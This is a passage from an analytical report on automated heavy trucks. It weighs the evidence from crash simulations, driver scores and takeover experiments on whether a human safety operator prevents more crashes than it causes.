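Simulations can test a truck in situations too rare or dangerous to test on the road. Aurora has run its system, the Aurora Driver, through millions of simulated near-crashes, based partly on NHTSA's list of the ways human-driven vehicles crash. It also recreated fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks that occurred on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, the Aurora Driver could have been driving the vehicle that set off the crash. Aurora reported that its system would have prevented all 29.

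This result is plausible, since staying awake and keeping a safe distance would be enough to avoid many fatal crashes.

The replays depend on several assumptions, and Aurora describes its method in only a few sentences. Modelers have to reconstruct the vehicles' speeds and positions from surviving records and choose when the automated system takes over from the simulated human. If it takes over ten seconds before the crash, it starts with the human's speed and lane, but if it takes over a mile earlier, it may never reach the dangerous position.

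The simulation must also predict what the system's sensors would have detected on a dark or wet road, and how other drivers would have reacted to a truck that behaved differently. Optimistic assumptions on any of these points would make the crashes look easier to prevent. Aurora could address this by publishing the reconstructions and showing how often the simulated truck still avoids the crash when the assumptions change.

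Even if every reconstruction was perfect, 29 crashes is a small sample. A system that failed to prevent 10% of such crashes would have about a 5% chance of preventing all 29.

The larger problem is that the study covers only one part of the earlier formula for the net reduction in serious truck crashes. It is evidence that *p*, the share of truck-driver-error crashes that automation would prevent, is high. It provides little evidence about *q*, the share of other crashes prevented, because Aurora counted only crashes in which its system would have replaced the initiating driver. It provides no evidence about *n*, the new crashes that automation would cause.

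Old records of crashes by human drivers can't contain the new kinds of failure that *n* measures. For example, a software update could cause a truck to brake hard, or many trucks could make the same mistake at the same roadworks on the same morning. A truck could prevent all 29 of the old crashes and still cause several new ones. Simulations based on NHTSA's list have the same limitation, because the list also describes crashes by human drivers.

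Aurora tries to find new failures by altering, in simulation, events that its trucks have encountered on the road. This helps, but a simulator can only produce dangers that come from its designers or its data. Aurora also trains its system on simulated near-crashes, so a good score on similar ones is weaker evidence than a good score on scenarios the developers have never seen.

Another kind of replay could help settle the argument over human overrides. When a safety operator takes control, Aurora may replay the event to see what the truck would have done otherwise. With enough replays, Aurora could estimate how many takeovers prevented a crash and how many made the situation more dangerous. Aurora uses the replays to improve its software, but its safety report doesn't include these counts.

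### Driver scores and independent tests

In 2025 Nauto, which sells dashboard cameras and driver-scoring software to fleets, gave Kodiak's system a safety score of 98 out of 100. The score, which Nauto also uses for human drivers, measures risky behaviour such as inattention, aggressive driving and traffic violations.

The score is reasonable evidence that Kodiak's truck drives smoothly and obeys the rules, but much weaker evidence about its crash risk. People who brake late or look at their phones probably crash more, so such a score can help a carrier decide which drivers need coaching. A computer gets some of its marks simply because it doesn't use a phone. Smooth driving on an ordinary day is also little evidence that the system would recognise an overturned trailer. Testing whether the score predicts crashes for automated trucks would require scores and crash counts from many automated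 fleets, and only a few such fleets exist.

Researchers at the University of Michigan have developed a more demanding test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of trying it on Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system for cars. The first part of the test resembles a driving exam with 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic. The researchers set the difficulty of each case by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard human drivers brake in similar situations. They ran each case three times, and the system failed a skill if it had a single collision.

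Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. When pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk in simulation, it hit them 79% of the time. It passed the test for cars cutting in front of it, but overreacted in 81% of cases. A test for trucks should also penalise unnecessary braking.

The second part estimates a crash rate by driving the system through simulated traffic. Dangerous events are too rare in ordinary traffic to simulate efficiently, so the researchers make them more common and correct for this afterwards. If a dangerous manoeuvre happens 1,000 times as often in the simulation as in real traffic, each crash that results counts as one-thousandth of a crash. Over *M* simulated miles, the estimated crash rate is

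(1/*M*) × Σ (real-world probability / simulated probability)

with one term in the sum for each crash. This method can measure a low crash rate with far fewer miles than ordinary driving would take.

Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The test also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers then fixed it. When the researchers simulated human drivers instead, the crash rate came within about 2% of Michigan's real rate. This supports the traffic model, but the correction can't account for dangers that never appear in the simulation.

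These results don't mean that commercial trucks would do as badly. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, and they tested it for city driving at up to 30 mph in good daytime weather. They also tested a Tesla on two skills on a real track, and it passed both.

Aurora and Kodiak do not appear to have published results from an independent test like this. A truck version would need to cover freeway speeds, roadworks, and both loaded and empty trailers. The testers would have to keep some scenarios secret so that developers couldn't train their systems to pass them. Regulators could then repeat the test after each major software update, without waiting for the fleet to build up a new crash record.

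## How a human supervisor can prevent or cause a crash

An override law depends on both the truck and the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes, but engineering tests examine only the truck. The theory of how people supervise automation, which is older than self-driving vehicles, predicts that a supervisor will prevent some crashes and cause others, and that the balance will shift as the automation improves.

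### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants that run automatically while an operator watches, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who has to notice when something goes wrong and then take control. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation makes people worse at both.

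Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced plant operator makes a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A truck driver who has just looked up from a phone and has to take over within seconds can't do this, and may not know that there is a car beside the trailer.

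The hardest problem for a human supervisor is staying attentive. Bainbridge, citing research from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Aurora's 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso takes more than nine hours at 65 mph. Traffic is more interesting to watch, so a truck's safety operator may stay alert for longer. But the operator has to notice the system's mistakes, which may be days or months apart.

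Experiments on rare hazards support part of this argument. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed five online experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in another. Drivers were about twice as likely to miss a hazard when hazards were rare. When drivers learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed more hazards in the 4% sessions even among the quarter that other people had rated most dangerous. Judging short clips is very different from supervising a truck, but dangerous mistakes by a mature automated driving system would be far rarer than hazards were in the 4% sessions.

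### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the idea to safety drivers in test vehicles. Let *f* be the number of failures per million miles that would end in a crash without a human, and *p* the chance that the human prevents one. The crashes that remain are

*f*(1 − *p*)

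The difficulty is that *p* depends on *f*. If a truck makes a dangerous mistake every hour, its operator stays ready to act. If it makes one a year, the operator probably doesn't. Koopman and Osyk therefore expect a dangerous middle stage, in which failures are still common enough to cause many crashes but too rare to keep the supervisor alert. These invented numbers show how that could happen:

| Failures per million miles (*f*) | Chance the human prevents a crash (*p*) | Crashes prevented | Crashes that remain |
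|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 30% | 0.015 | 0.035 |

When failures fall from 10 to 0.5 per million miles, the system becomes 20 times as reliable, yet the supervised truck crashes twice as often. A company would be wrong to relax supervision at that point, or to remove the operator, because without one the truck would have 0.5 crashes per million miles instead of 0.2. This relationship between reliability and crashes is a hypothesis that nobody has measured for trucks.

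In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a car that might run a stop sign. The driver will be ready to brake at every sign if the car stops at only half of them, but hardly any driver will be ready if it runs one after stopping at 999 in a row.

The kind of failure also changes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions* that engineers fix the dangerous behaviour that safety drivers report. Drivers report what they can easily spot, so the mistakes that remain are increasingly hard to spot, and *p* would fall even if the drivers stayed just as alert.

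### How a supervisor can fail or cause a crash

A supervisor may miss a failure. They might see a stopped car ahead and assume that the truck will change lanes, as it has hundreds of times before. The truck would also have crashed with an empty cab, so the supervisor did not make the outcome worse. But relying on a supervisor does harm if it leads a company to put an unfinished system on the road, expecting the supervisor to catch its mistakes.

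A late takeover usually makes a crash less severe, but it can make one worse. If the truck has already begun to brake hard, a startled driver may cancel the braking and swerve. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,031 takeovers in cars with Level 2 systems that were closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the car came within fewer seconds of a collision during the five seconds after the system disengaged than during the five seconds before. The gap was already shrinking, so the takeovers may not have caused this, but drivers often faced the most dangerous moment just after taking over.

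Some takeovers are unnecessary or wrong. A driver may react to one hazard and miss another. In 2018, a Waymo test driver avoided a merging car and hit a motorcycle. According to Waymo's *the very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the system would have avoided the collision. Cautious takeovers seem to be common. HASS COE's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), a US Department of Transportation study of California test reports, found that human drivers initiated 86% of disengagements on average, some of them only as a precaution. One Tesla user quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) said "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out" to explain taking over before a left turn through oncoming traffic.

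People also take over for reasons unrelated to the automation's performance. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night when no managers were there. She also cites a finding that people left decisions to a computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. A truck operator who followed that pattern would intervene most in heavy traffic, where a hurried lane change is most dangerous.

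Another kind of error is confusion over whether the driver or the system is in control. A driver may tap the brake and assume the system is still steering when it has switched off completely. A driver may also misunderstand what the system can do. Bloomfield and colleagues mention truck drivers who used Level 2 features as if they were Level 3 and stopped paying attention.

If a supervisor switches the system off without realising it, nobody may be in control of the truck. This might happen if they knock the steering wheel while reaching for a drink. Designers can make this less likely by requiring a firmer push on the wheel, but that also makes a deliberate takeover harder.

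Handing control back to the system can also go wrong. A driver might steer around a crash scene, press the button to re-engage the system and let go of the wheel. If the system stays off because it can't detect the lane markings, neither the driver nor the system is steering. If it switches on while the truck is straddling two lanes, it may steer back towards a lane that another vehicle now occupies.

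### How a supervisor can prevent a crash

A supervisor helps most clearly by responding in time to a hazard that the system misses or handles badly. The best public data on such rescues come from Waymo's cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what would have happened without it. It found 27 cases in which the operator had prevented a collision or minor contact, about one every 226,000 miles. In two more, the operator had made an actual collision less severe.

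In one case, the operator avoided a crash with a driver coming the wrong way late at night. In a simulation without the operator's intervention, the Waymo car braked to a stop in its lane and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. In another case, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the simulated car had slowed only from 44 mph to 31 mph when they collided. The system had detected the danger in both cases, but the operator's response worked better. In four other cases, a car tried to pass on the right as the Waymo car was about to turn right, and the operator took over before the turn.

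These results depend on Waymo's own simulator, including its model of how other drivers would have reacted. The cars also drove on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. More importantly, the operators were busy. Schwall and colleagues found a simulated contact after fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, which implies at least 29,000 disengagements, or one every 210 miles. Many were probably routine, but the job was not the long, uneventful watch that Bainbridge described. The same operators might do worse in a truck where they had to take over only once in 100,000 miles.

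A person aboard could also help when a truck breaks down. They may smell a hot wheel bearing or feel a trailer tyre coming apart before any sensor detects a fault. If the truck has stopped in a traffic lane, a licensed driver may be able to move it to the shoulder and then put out warning triangles. Either action could prevent another vehicle from running into the truck.

A person in the cab can also deal with police and bystanders. An officer may wave traffic across the median or down the wrong side of a road with gestures that the software can't interpret. A bystander may shout that somebody is trapped under the trailer. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, a person aboard might well have realised that the car must not move. Someone in the cab can tell firefighters what the truck is carrying and assure them that it won't drive off.

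In most breakdowns and roadside conversations, a person has minutes to respond, which suits people much better than an emergency at 65 mph. Bainbridge concluded that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure. The person helping doesn't necessarily need to have been watching the road. An observer with a licence could move a stopped truck, and a remote assistant could talk to a police officer if the data link worked. These cases are therefore a stronger argument for having someone available than for requiring a safety operator.

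### The break-even condition

A simple formula brings the benefits and harms together. Let *u* be the number of needless or faulty interventions per million miles, and *c* the chance that one of them causes a crash. A human supervisor reduces the number of crashes only if

*fp* > *uc*

The left side is the number of crashes the human prevents per million miles, and the right side is the number the human causes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) presents a more general method for choosing between a person and a machine. It accounts for how often failures occur, how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and how serious each mistake is.

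The numbers in these two cases are invented. The less reliable truck has *f* = 0.5, *p* = 0.6, *u* = 50 and *c* = 0.002. The human prevents 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 crashes per million miles and causes 50 × 0.002 = 0.1, so total crashes fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per million miles.

For the more reliable truck, *f* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.3, so the human prevents only 0.015 crashes per million miles. If *c* is still 0.002, the human helps only if

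*u* < 0.015 / 0.002 = 7.5

For a truck that drives 225,000 miles a year, that allows about 1.7 needless or faulty interventions a year. If *u* stayed at 50, or about 11 a year, a supervisor who made the less reliable truck safer would nearly triple the more reliable truck's crash rate, from 0.05 to 0.135 per million miles.

However, *u* might not stay at 50, because a more reliable truck gives its operator fewer reasons to worry. Song and Wolfe found that drivers needed stronger signs of danger to identify a hazard when hazards were rare. An operator who became harder to alarm in the same way would miss more failures but also make fewer needless takeovers. A developer would have to measure *p* and *u* together to know which effect is larger.

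Waymo's 2019 record gives a rough check on *c*. Its cars had 19 actual contacts with an operator aboard, and in 13 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Even if takeovers had caused all 19, the operators would have prevented more contacts than they caused. On that assumption, 19 contacts in at least 29,000 disengagements would put *c* at about 0.0007 at most, a third of the invented value. The true figure for needless takeovers could be higher, because routine disengagements lower the average and the count may leave out collisions that happened well after a takeover. A sudden manoeuvre is also riskier in a loaded truck on a freeway than in a car on a city street.

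A low *c* makes cautious takeovers sensible. Suppose a takeover has a 60% chance of preventing a crash if the system is failing, and a 0.2% chance of causing one if it isn't. The operator should take over whenever the chance of a failure exceeds about one in 300. Most of those takeovers would turn out unnecessary, so a high *u* doesn't by itself show that operators are doing a bad job.

The calculation also needs to separate urgent failures from slow ones. For the less reliable truck, perhaps 0.4 of the 0.5 failures are urgent and the human prevents half of those crashes, while the other 0.1 are breakdowns that the human always handles. The human still prevents 0.3 crashes in total, but a third of that benefit comes from breakdowns that someone who wasn't watching the road could also have handled.

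### Severity and the person aboard

Counting crashes gives a scraped mirror the same weight as a fatal collision. A supervisor of the more reliable truck who made 50 needless or faulty interventions per million miles would prevent 0.015 crashes and cause 0.1 over that distance. Supervision would still be worthwhile if the prevented crashes were, on average, more than seven times as harmful as the ones the supervisor caused. This is possible if the supervisor mostly prevents full-speed collisions with stopped traffic and causes minor sideswipes, but less plausible if the mistakes include swerves that roll a loaded trailer.

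The formula's *p* also counts a takeover as a failure if it only makes the crash less severe. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a driver who braked one second too late hit the obstacle at 36 mph instead of 65 mph. That reduces the truck's kinetic energy at impact by about 70%, which could save a life.

However, a supervisor in the truck is one more person who can die in a crash. Large-truck crashes in 2024 killed about 0.21 truck occupants for each person who died outside the truck. If the same ratio applied to supervised automated trucks, a supervisor would have to reduce deaths outside the truck by about 17% to offset the deaths inside it. The threshold may be lower, since automated trucks might have fewer of the single-vehicle crashes that kill truckers.

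### Designs that change the balance

The usual way to raise *p* is to monitor the driver. Koopman recommends cameras that track the driver's eyes and detect phone use, and a system that actively helps the driver stay attentive. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes how some cars instead switch the automation off if the driver stops paying attention. In a moving truck, that would give control to a driver who isn't ready to take it. Koopman prefers that the vehicle drive more cautiously and, if the driver still doesn't respond, bring itself to a safe stop.

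Training can help with rare emergencies. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice in a realistic simulator if that is impossible. She advised against making the automation fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A truck that steers against the pull of a failing tyre masks the fault until it can no longer compensate, so it should warn the operator as soon as it starts to correct.

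Attention and training cannot help if the truck swerves faster than a person can react. Koopman regards such failures as design defects and thinks supervisors should not be blamed for them. Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a process should shut itself down whenever that is simple and cheap. A truck can often do this by pulling over, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. Better automatic responses lower *f*, which leaves the human with fewer crashes to prevent and makes needless takeovers harder to justify.

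A display of what the truck has detected could reduce *u*, since an operator who sees a merging car on it has less reason to grab the wheel. But it could also lower *p* if operators came to trust the display and stopped checking the road.

A truck could lower *c* by keeping its emergency braking and blind-spot checks running after the human takes control, so that it resists a lane change into an occupied lane. A stop button that starts the truck's own safe stop would lower *c* more, because the person pressing it could not swerve or brake too hard. But it would also prevent fewer crashes than a steering wheel, because the person could not steer out of the path of an oncoming car.

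## Experiments on drivers taking back control

Whether a human override helps depends on how often people take control in time and how well they drive afterwards. To test this, researchers let a person stop driving, prompt them to take over and record what happens next. Most of these experiments have used cars. The few studies of professional truck drivers found average takeover times from about one second to more than five, depending mainly on what the drivers had been doing and how urgent the takeover was.

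### Truck drivers with no deadline

Zhang (2021), in *Taking Back the Wheel*, tested 22 professional truck drivers in a truck cab on a moving simulator. Each drove the second truck of a two-truck convoy at 80 km/h (50 mph), 0.8 seconds behind the first. The automation did all the driving and needed no supervision. On one trip the drivers watched the road anyway, on another they used a handheld tablet, and on a third they kept their eyes closed. After four minutes of watching, or eight minutes in the other two conditions, a message and a sound signaled them to take over. They had no deadline and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they felt ready.

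| Before the request | Average time to take over | Slowest driver | Average time until hands moved | Average time from then to the button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 2.45 s | 3.80 s | 0.78 s | 1.67 s |
| Using a tablet | 5.53 s | 8.54 s | 0.91 s | 4.61 s |
| Eyes closed | 5.42 s | 11.31 s | 1.89 s | 3.53 s |

Drivers with a tablet started to move almost as soon as drivers who were watching the road. Most of their delay came from putting the tablet down, and two of them also had to change their glasses. Among drivers with their eyes closed, six had leaned back to rest and had to adjust their seats before they could drive. Another seemed to have fallen asleep and looked confused for the first few seconds after waking.

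Zhang repeated the experiment with a different group of truck drivers and fixed the tablet to the console. These drivers took over 2.8 seconds sooner on average than those who had held the tablet, a bigger improvement than most warning designs could achieve. Mounting the tablet did not help drivers who were resting. The slowest takeover in the second experiment took 13.27 seconds. In both experiments, every takeover slower than about 8.6 seconds came from a driver who had closed their eyes and apparently fallen asleep within eight minutes of automated driving.

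Results from cars may be too optimistic for trucks. When 18 car drivers did the first experiment in a car cab, those with a tablet took over in 4.43 seconds on average, about a second faster than the truck drivers. A truck cab is bigger, so the truck drivers may have had to move the tablet farther, and they were also older.

### Urgent takeovers

Drivers respond much faster in an emergency. Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020), in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, report that truck drivers in their earlier simulator study took an average of 1.35 seconds to take over in 755 time-critical takeovers, and that 99.7% of the times were within 2.82 seconds.

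The second figure equals the average plus three standard deviations (1.35 + 3 × 0.49), so the researchers seem to have calculated it from a bell curve instead of counting the slow responses. This makes it less reliable, because reaction times usually have a long tail on the slow side that a bell curve leaves out. Some of the 755 takeovers could have taken well over three seconds.

Lotz and colleagues then moved to a test track in Germany with an automated Mercedes truck. They recruited 27 professional drivers and analysed data from 20, mostly because of problems in synchronising the eye tracker. The truck drove itself at about 90 km/h (56 mph) along the straights of an oval track, and the drivers steered through the curves. On the straights they could play a geography quiz on a mounted tablet. They faced three kinds of takeover:

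- a yellow warning with a ten-second countdown before each curve
- a red warning at an unannounced point on the straight
- a red warning together with a sudden jerk of the steering, which moved the truck about 20 cm to the right

In the main part of the experiment, drivers whose hands were off the wheel looked at the road after 0.36 seconds on average, touched the wheel after 0.73 seconds and made their first steering or pedal input after 1.09 seconds. The slowest first input took 2.31 seconds. The jerk brought the average down to 0.84 seconds, perhaps because drivers reacted to it by instinct. Playing the quiz made no measurable difference, but some drivers ignored it.

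These times are about a fifth of those for Zhang's tablet users. The alarm was urgent and the drivers had nothing in their hands. A light turn of the wheel or a 5% movement of a pedal was enough to count as a reaction, whereas Zhang's drivers waited until they felt ready to drive. Lotz and colleagues describe their times as probably about as quick as possible for such situations. Two of the three researchers worked for Daimler, which made the truck, but a bigger reason for caution is that they did not measure how well anyone drove after taking over. The drivers also had no obstacle to avoid.

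### Takeover times as distances

The distances below assume that the truck holds 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, until the driver responds.

| Experiment | Average time | Distance | Slow end | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotz and colleagues, test track | 1.09 s | 32 m | 2.31 s | 67 m |
| Lotz and colleagues, simulator | 1.35 s | 39 m | 2.82 s (calculated) | 82 m |
| Zhang, watching the road | 2.45 s | 71 m | 3.80 s | 110 m |
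| Zhang, handheld tablet | 5.53 s | 160 m | 8.54 s | 248 m |
| Zhang, eyes closed | 5.42 s | 157 m | 11.31 s | 328 m |
| Zhang, second experiment, all conditions | 2.99 s | 87 m | 13.27 s | 385 m |

The loaded truck in the earlier example needs another 94 m to stop once the brakes take effect. An average driver using a handheld tablet would therefore stop about 254 m after the request to take over, and the slowest driver with eyes closed about 422 m after it. Either driver could stop in time if the system detected a blocked lane a kilometre away, but if it detected the blockage only 200 m away, even the average tablet user would hit the obstacle at speed.

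The truck can shorten this distance by slowing down before the driver takes over. If it brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s², from the moment it alerts the driver, it will have travelled 137 m and slowed to 46 mph after 5.53 seconds. The driver can stop it in another 48 m, which reduces the total from 254 m to 185 m. The driver also takes over a slower truck, although the vehicles behind have to react to the braking.

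A takeover time based on the average driver would be too short for the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. A United Nations regulation requires Level 3 systems to give drivers at least ten seconds to take back control, but the slowest driver in each of Zhang's experiments needed longer.

### What makes takeovers slower

Zhang also led a meta-analysis of 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, only three of which involved trucks. The averages ranged from under one second to about 20 seconds. To find out why they varied, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within each study, looked for correlations across the studies, and then combined both approaches in one statistical model.

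All three methods produced similar results. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they had already taken over before in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. In the car studies, holding a device added about 1 to 1.5 seconds, less than the difference between Zhang's two truck experiments.

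Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between people, so a task that adds two seconds to the average may add much more for the slowest drivers. In an experiment with car drivers who had no deadline, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds (*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*). A truck at 65 mph travels about 745 m in 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver might have taken over much faster in an emergency, so the figure is better evidence about comfortable handovers than about crash risk.

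The effect of practice is a greater concern for a law requiring a human override. In most experiments, volunteers rehearse the takeover and then repeat it several times. A driver whose system works well may go months without an urgent takeover, and will probably then be slower than the average volunteer.

### Why a fast reaction can be a bad takeover

A driver can grab the wheel within a second without knowing what is in the next lane. Researchers therefore also measure how steadily drivers steer, how hard they brake and whether they understand the traffic around them.

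In Zhang's first truck experiment, drivers who had used the tablet or closed their eyes wandered more within their lane after taking back control than drivers who had been watching the road, but the difference disappeared within about 20 seconds. The second experiment did not reproduce this difference. Slight extra wandering would matter more beside a roadworks barrier than in an empty simulator lane.

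The drivers took longer to restore a safe gap. They began 0.8 seconds behind the lead truck and needed about a minute and a half to drop back to a steady 2.7 seconds. When they drove manually throughout, they kept about 3.2 seconds. Those who had been watching the road took over fastest but then stayed closest to the lead truck, possibly because they had grown used to the short gap.

Zhang made the lead truck brake hard for two seconds after the driver had taken over. In the first experiment, which did not include drivers who had closed their eyes, the braking began three seconds after the takeover, and nobody crashed. The second experiment included such drivers and started the braking immediately after the takeover. One of the 22 drivers reacted too late and hit the truck ahead. One crash in 22 is too little data to estimate a crash rate, since it is compatible with a true risk from 0.1%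 to 23%, but it shows that pressing the button doesn't prove that a driver is ready.

Even a fast reaction can be too slow if the truck is following too closely. Zhang describes Japanese experiments in which alert drivers followed a truck at a gap of 0.45 seconds and braked about 0.6 seconds after its brake lights came on. They could avoid a collision only by braking harder than the truck in front.

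Understanding the traffic takes longer than any of these physical responses. Lu, Coster and De Winter (2017), cited by Zhang, showed people video clips of traffic and found that they might need up to 20 seconds to understand it. A truck at 65 mph travels 580 m in that time. In another experiment that Zhang reviews, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave car drivers seven seconds to take over, which many researchers consider long enough to avoid a crash. The drivers still made riskier evasive manoeuvres, and checked their mirrors less, than people who had been driving all along. A truck driver who misses a mirror check could steer the trailer into a car.

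In one of Zhang's truck experiments, some drivers followed a lead truck with a live view of the road ahead projected on its rear doors, and others followed an ordinary truck. When the automation failed, both groups took over equally fast, but those who had seen the road ahead responded less violently. Measuring only takeover times would have missed this difference in quality.

### Warnings and undetected failures

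In all the truck experiments above except the sudden-failure test, the system prompted the driver to act, whereas a safety operator often gets no prompt.

UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 72 volunteers rode in a simulated Level 3 car that began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. The probability of a collision was 6% with a timely warning and as high as 52% without one. Heavy traffic raised the volunteers' mental workload and often outweighed the benefit of the warning.

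In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), each person made four drives of about five minutes at 35 to 38 mph. At some point between the second and fourth minute, the car shortened its following distance without announcing it. If the vehicle ahead then slowed and the two were less than five seconds from colliding, the screen either told the driver to brake or showed nothing.

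The gap between 6% and 52% is large enough that warnings probably help, but neither number can be applied directly to trucks. The researchers used a gaming wheel and three monitors, and the 50 people whose data they kept for the later paper were aged 19 to 39. A trained operator, whose whole job is to watch for mistakes, should notice more of them, but a loaded truck at 65 mph would be harder to stop.

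It is also unclear how many of the crashes in the 52% the drivers failed to prevent and how many, if any, they caused by taking over clumsily. The simulated car was set to keep its shorter following distance if nobody intervened, so it would not necessarily have crashed. The drives ended early when someone took control and then hit something.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the system's ability to detect its own failures. If it warns the driver of a share *w* of them, and the two collision rates hold, the overall rate is

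0.06*w* + 0.52(1 − *w*)

The collision rate is 29% if half of failures are detected and about 11% if 90% are detected. Nearly half of the remaining collisions in the 90% case come from the 10% of failures that gave no warning, so a louder alarm would not help with them.

Warning the driver earlier may help. Zhang tested a car system that asked the driver to watch the road 12 seconds before a possible hazard, and then to take over 5 seconds before it if the hazard was real. The 41 participants took over sooner and kept a larger safety margin than with the takeover request alone. But after an early warning that turned out to be a false alarm, they were less likely to get their hands and feet ready at the next one, although they still looked up. On a real road, most early warnings would be false alarms.

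### Attention and sleepiness on a real motorway

*Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving* (Castritius, Schubert and colleagues, 2021) studied ten professional drivers on the motorway between Munich and Nuremberg. A Level 2 system steered the rear truck of a two-truck convoy and kept its distance from the lead truck while the driver supervised. The researchers compared 33 convoy trips with 20 ordinary ones, each about two hours long.

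The supervising drivers did better than vigilance theory would suggest. They looked at the road ahead about 90% of the time, the same as when they drove normally. They also reported feeling no sleepier than on the ordinary trips. On a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), the highest rating at the end of any trip was 5.5, after an ordinary drive.

Drivers paid less attention to the road during the handover. In the 30 seconds after the convoy began to separate, drivers of the rear truck spent 42% of the time looking at the display and 55% looking at the road. The driver in front also kept checking the display, despite having nothing to do. For some of that time, nobody in either truck may have been watching the traffic. Castritius and colleagues suggest putting the display nearer the driver's line of sight, which would probably help, as would a simpler message.

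Several features of the study kept the drivers awake. A researcher with an eye tracker sat beside them. The convoy was meant to run for only 82 km of each 145 km trip, and traffic and technical faults kept interrupting it. One driver told the researchers that "with eight hours driving time or nine hours, it will definitely be different". Complete gaze data for normal driving came from six people.

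Some evidence supports that suspicion. Castritius and colleagues cite a simulator study by Hjälmdahl and colleagues (2017), in which truck drivers reported feeling sleepier after driving in a fully automated convoy than after driving manually, but not after driving in a partly automated one. Having to supervise may keep people awake for a while, which would favour a safety operator over a Level 3 driver on this point. But the drives lasted only 45 minutes, and nobody has shown that supervising still keeps people awake in the eighth hour.

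### Short sessions and expected takeovers

The experiments prompted takeovers far more often than a mature system would. On the German test track, 20 drivers each drove five laps and made 356 takeovers in total, or about one every two miles. No automated stretch lasted longer than 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Zhang's drivers never had more than eight minutes of automation at a time.

The volunteers also knew what the experiment was about. The drivers on the test track had practised seven takeovers before the main trials, with a safety engineer sitting behind them. These conditions make people faster, so the short takeover times are closer to truck drivers' best than to what a carrier should expect on an ordinary night.

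Simulators can also err in the other direction, because a driver who can't get hurt may take a request less seriously. Zhang's participants also had no reason to rush. Pipkorn and colleagues addressed this by testing car drivers on a track in *Automation Aftereffects* (2021). The drivers approached roadworks behind another vehicle, sometimes after driving manually and sometimes after a short or long period of automation. Everyone switched the automation off well before the roadworks, and nobody crashed. After automation, the drivers began steering no later than they did when driving manually, though they went slightly faster.

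Those effects were milder than expected from simulator studies. Real danger may have made the drivers more careful, but they also received the request before the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed the roadworks. The result is good evidence that people can handle a well-timed request after a period of automation. It is much weaker evidence that a safety operator can do the job they are there for, which is to intervene when a truck fails to recognise a closed lane and drives towards it without issuing a request.

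### Which terms of the break-even condition the experiments measure

In the break-even condition, *fp* > *uc*, the takeover experiments mostly help estimate *p*, the chance that the human prevents a crash when the system fails. Takeover times give only an upper limit on *p*. If a crash is three seconds away and 80% of drivers respond within three seconds, *p* can't exceed 80%. It will be lower because some of those drivers will respond too late to stop or will steer the wrong way.

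The most direct test of truck drivers who are watching the road is Zhang's experiment, in which a sudden system failure exposed a stationary truck ahead. All 22 drivers avoided it, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%. The drivers had also just practised takeovers in several trials, so their *p* may be much higher than that of an operator who has not intervened for months.

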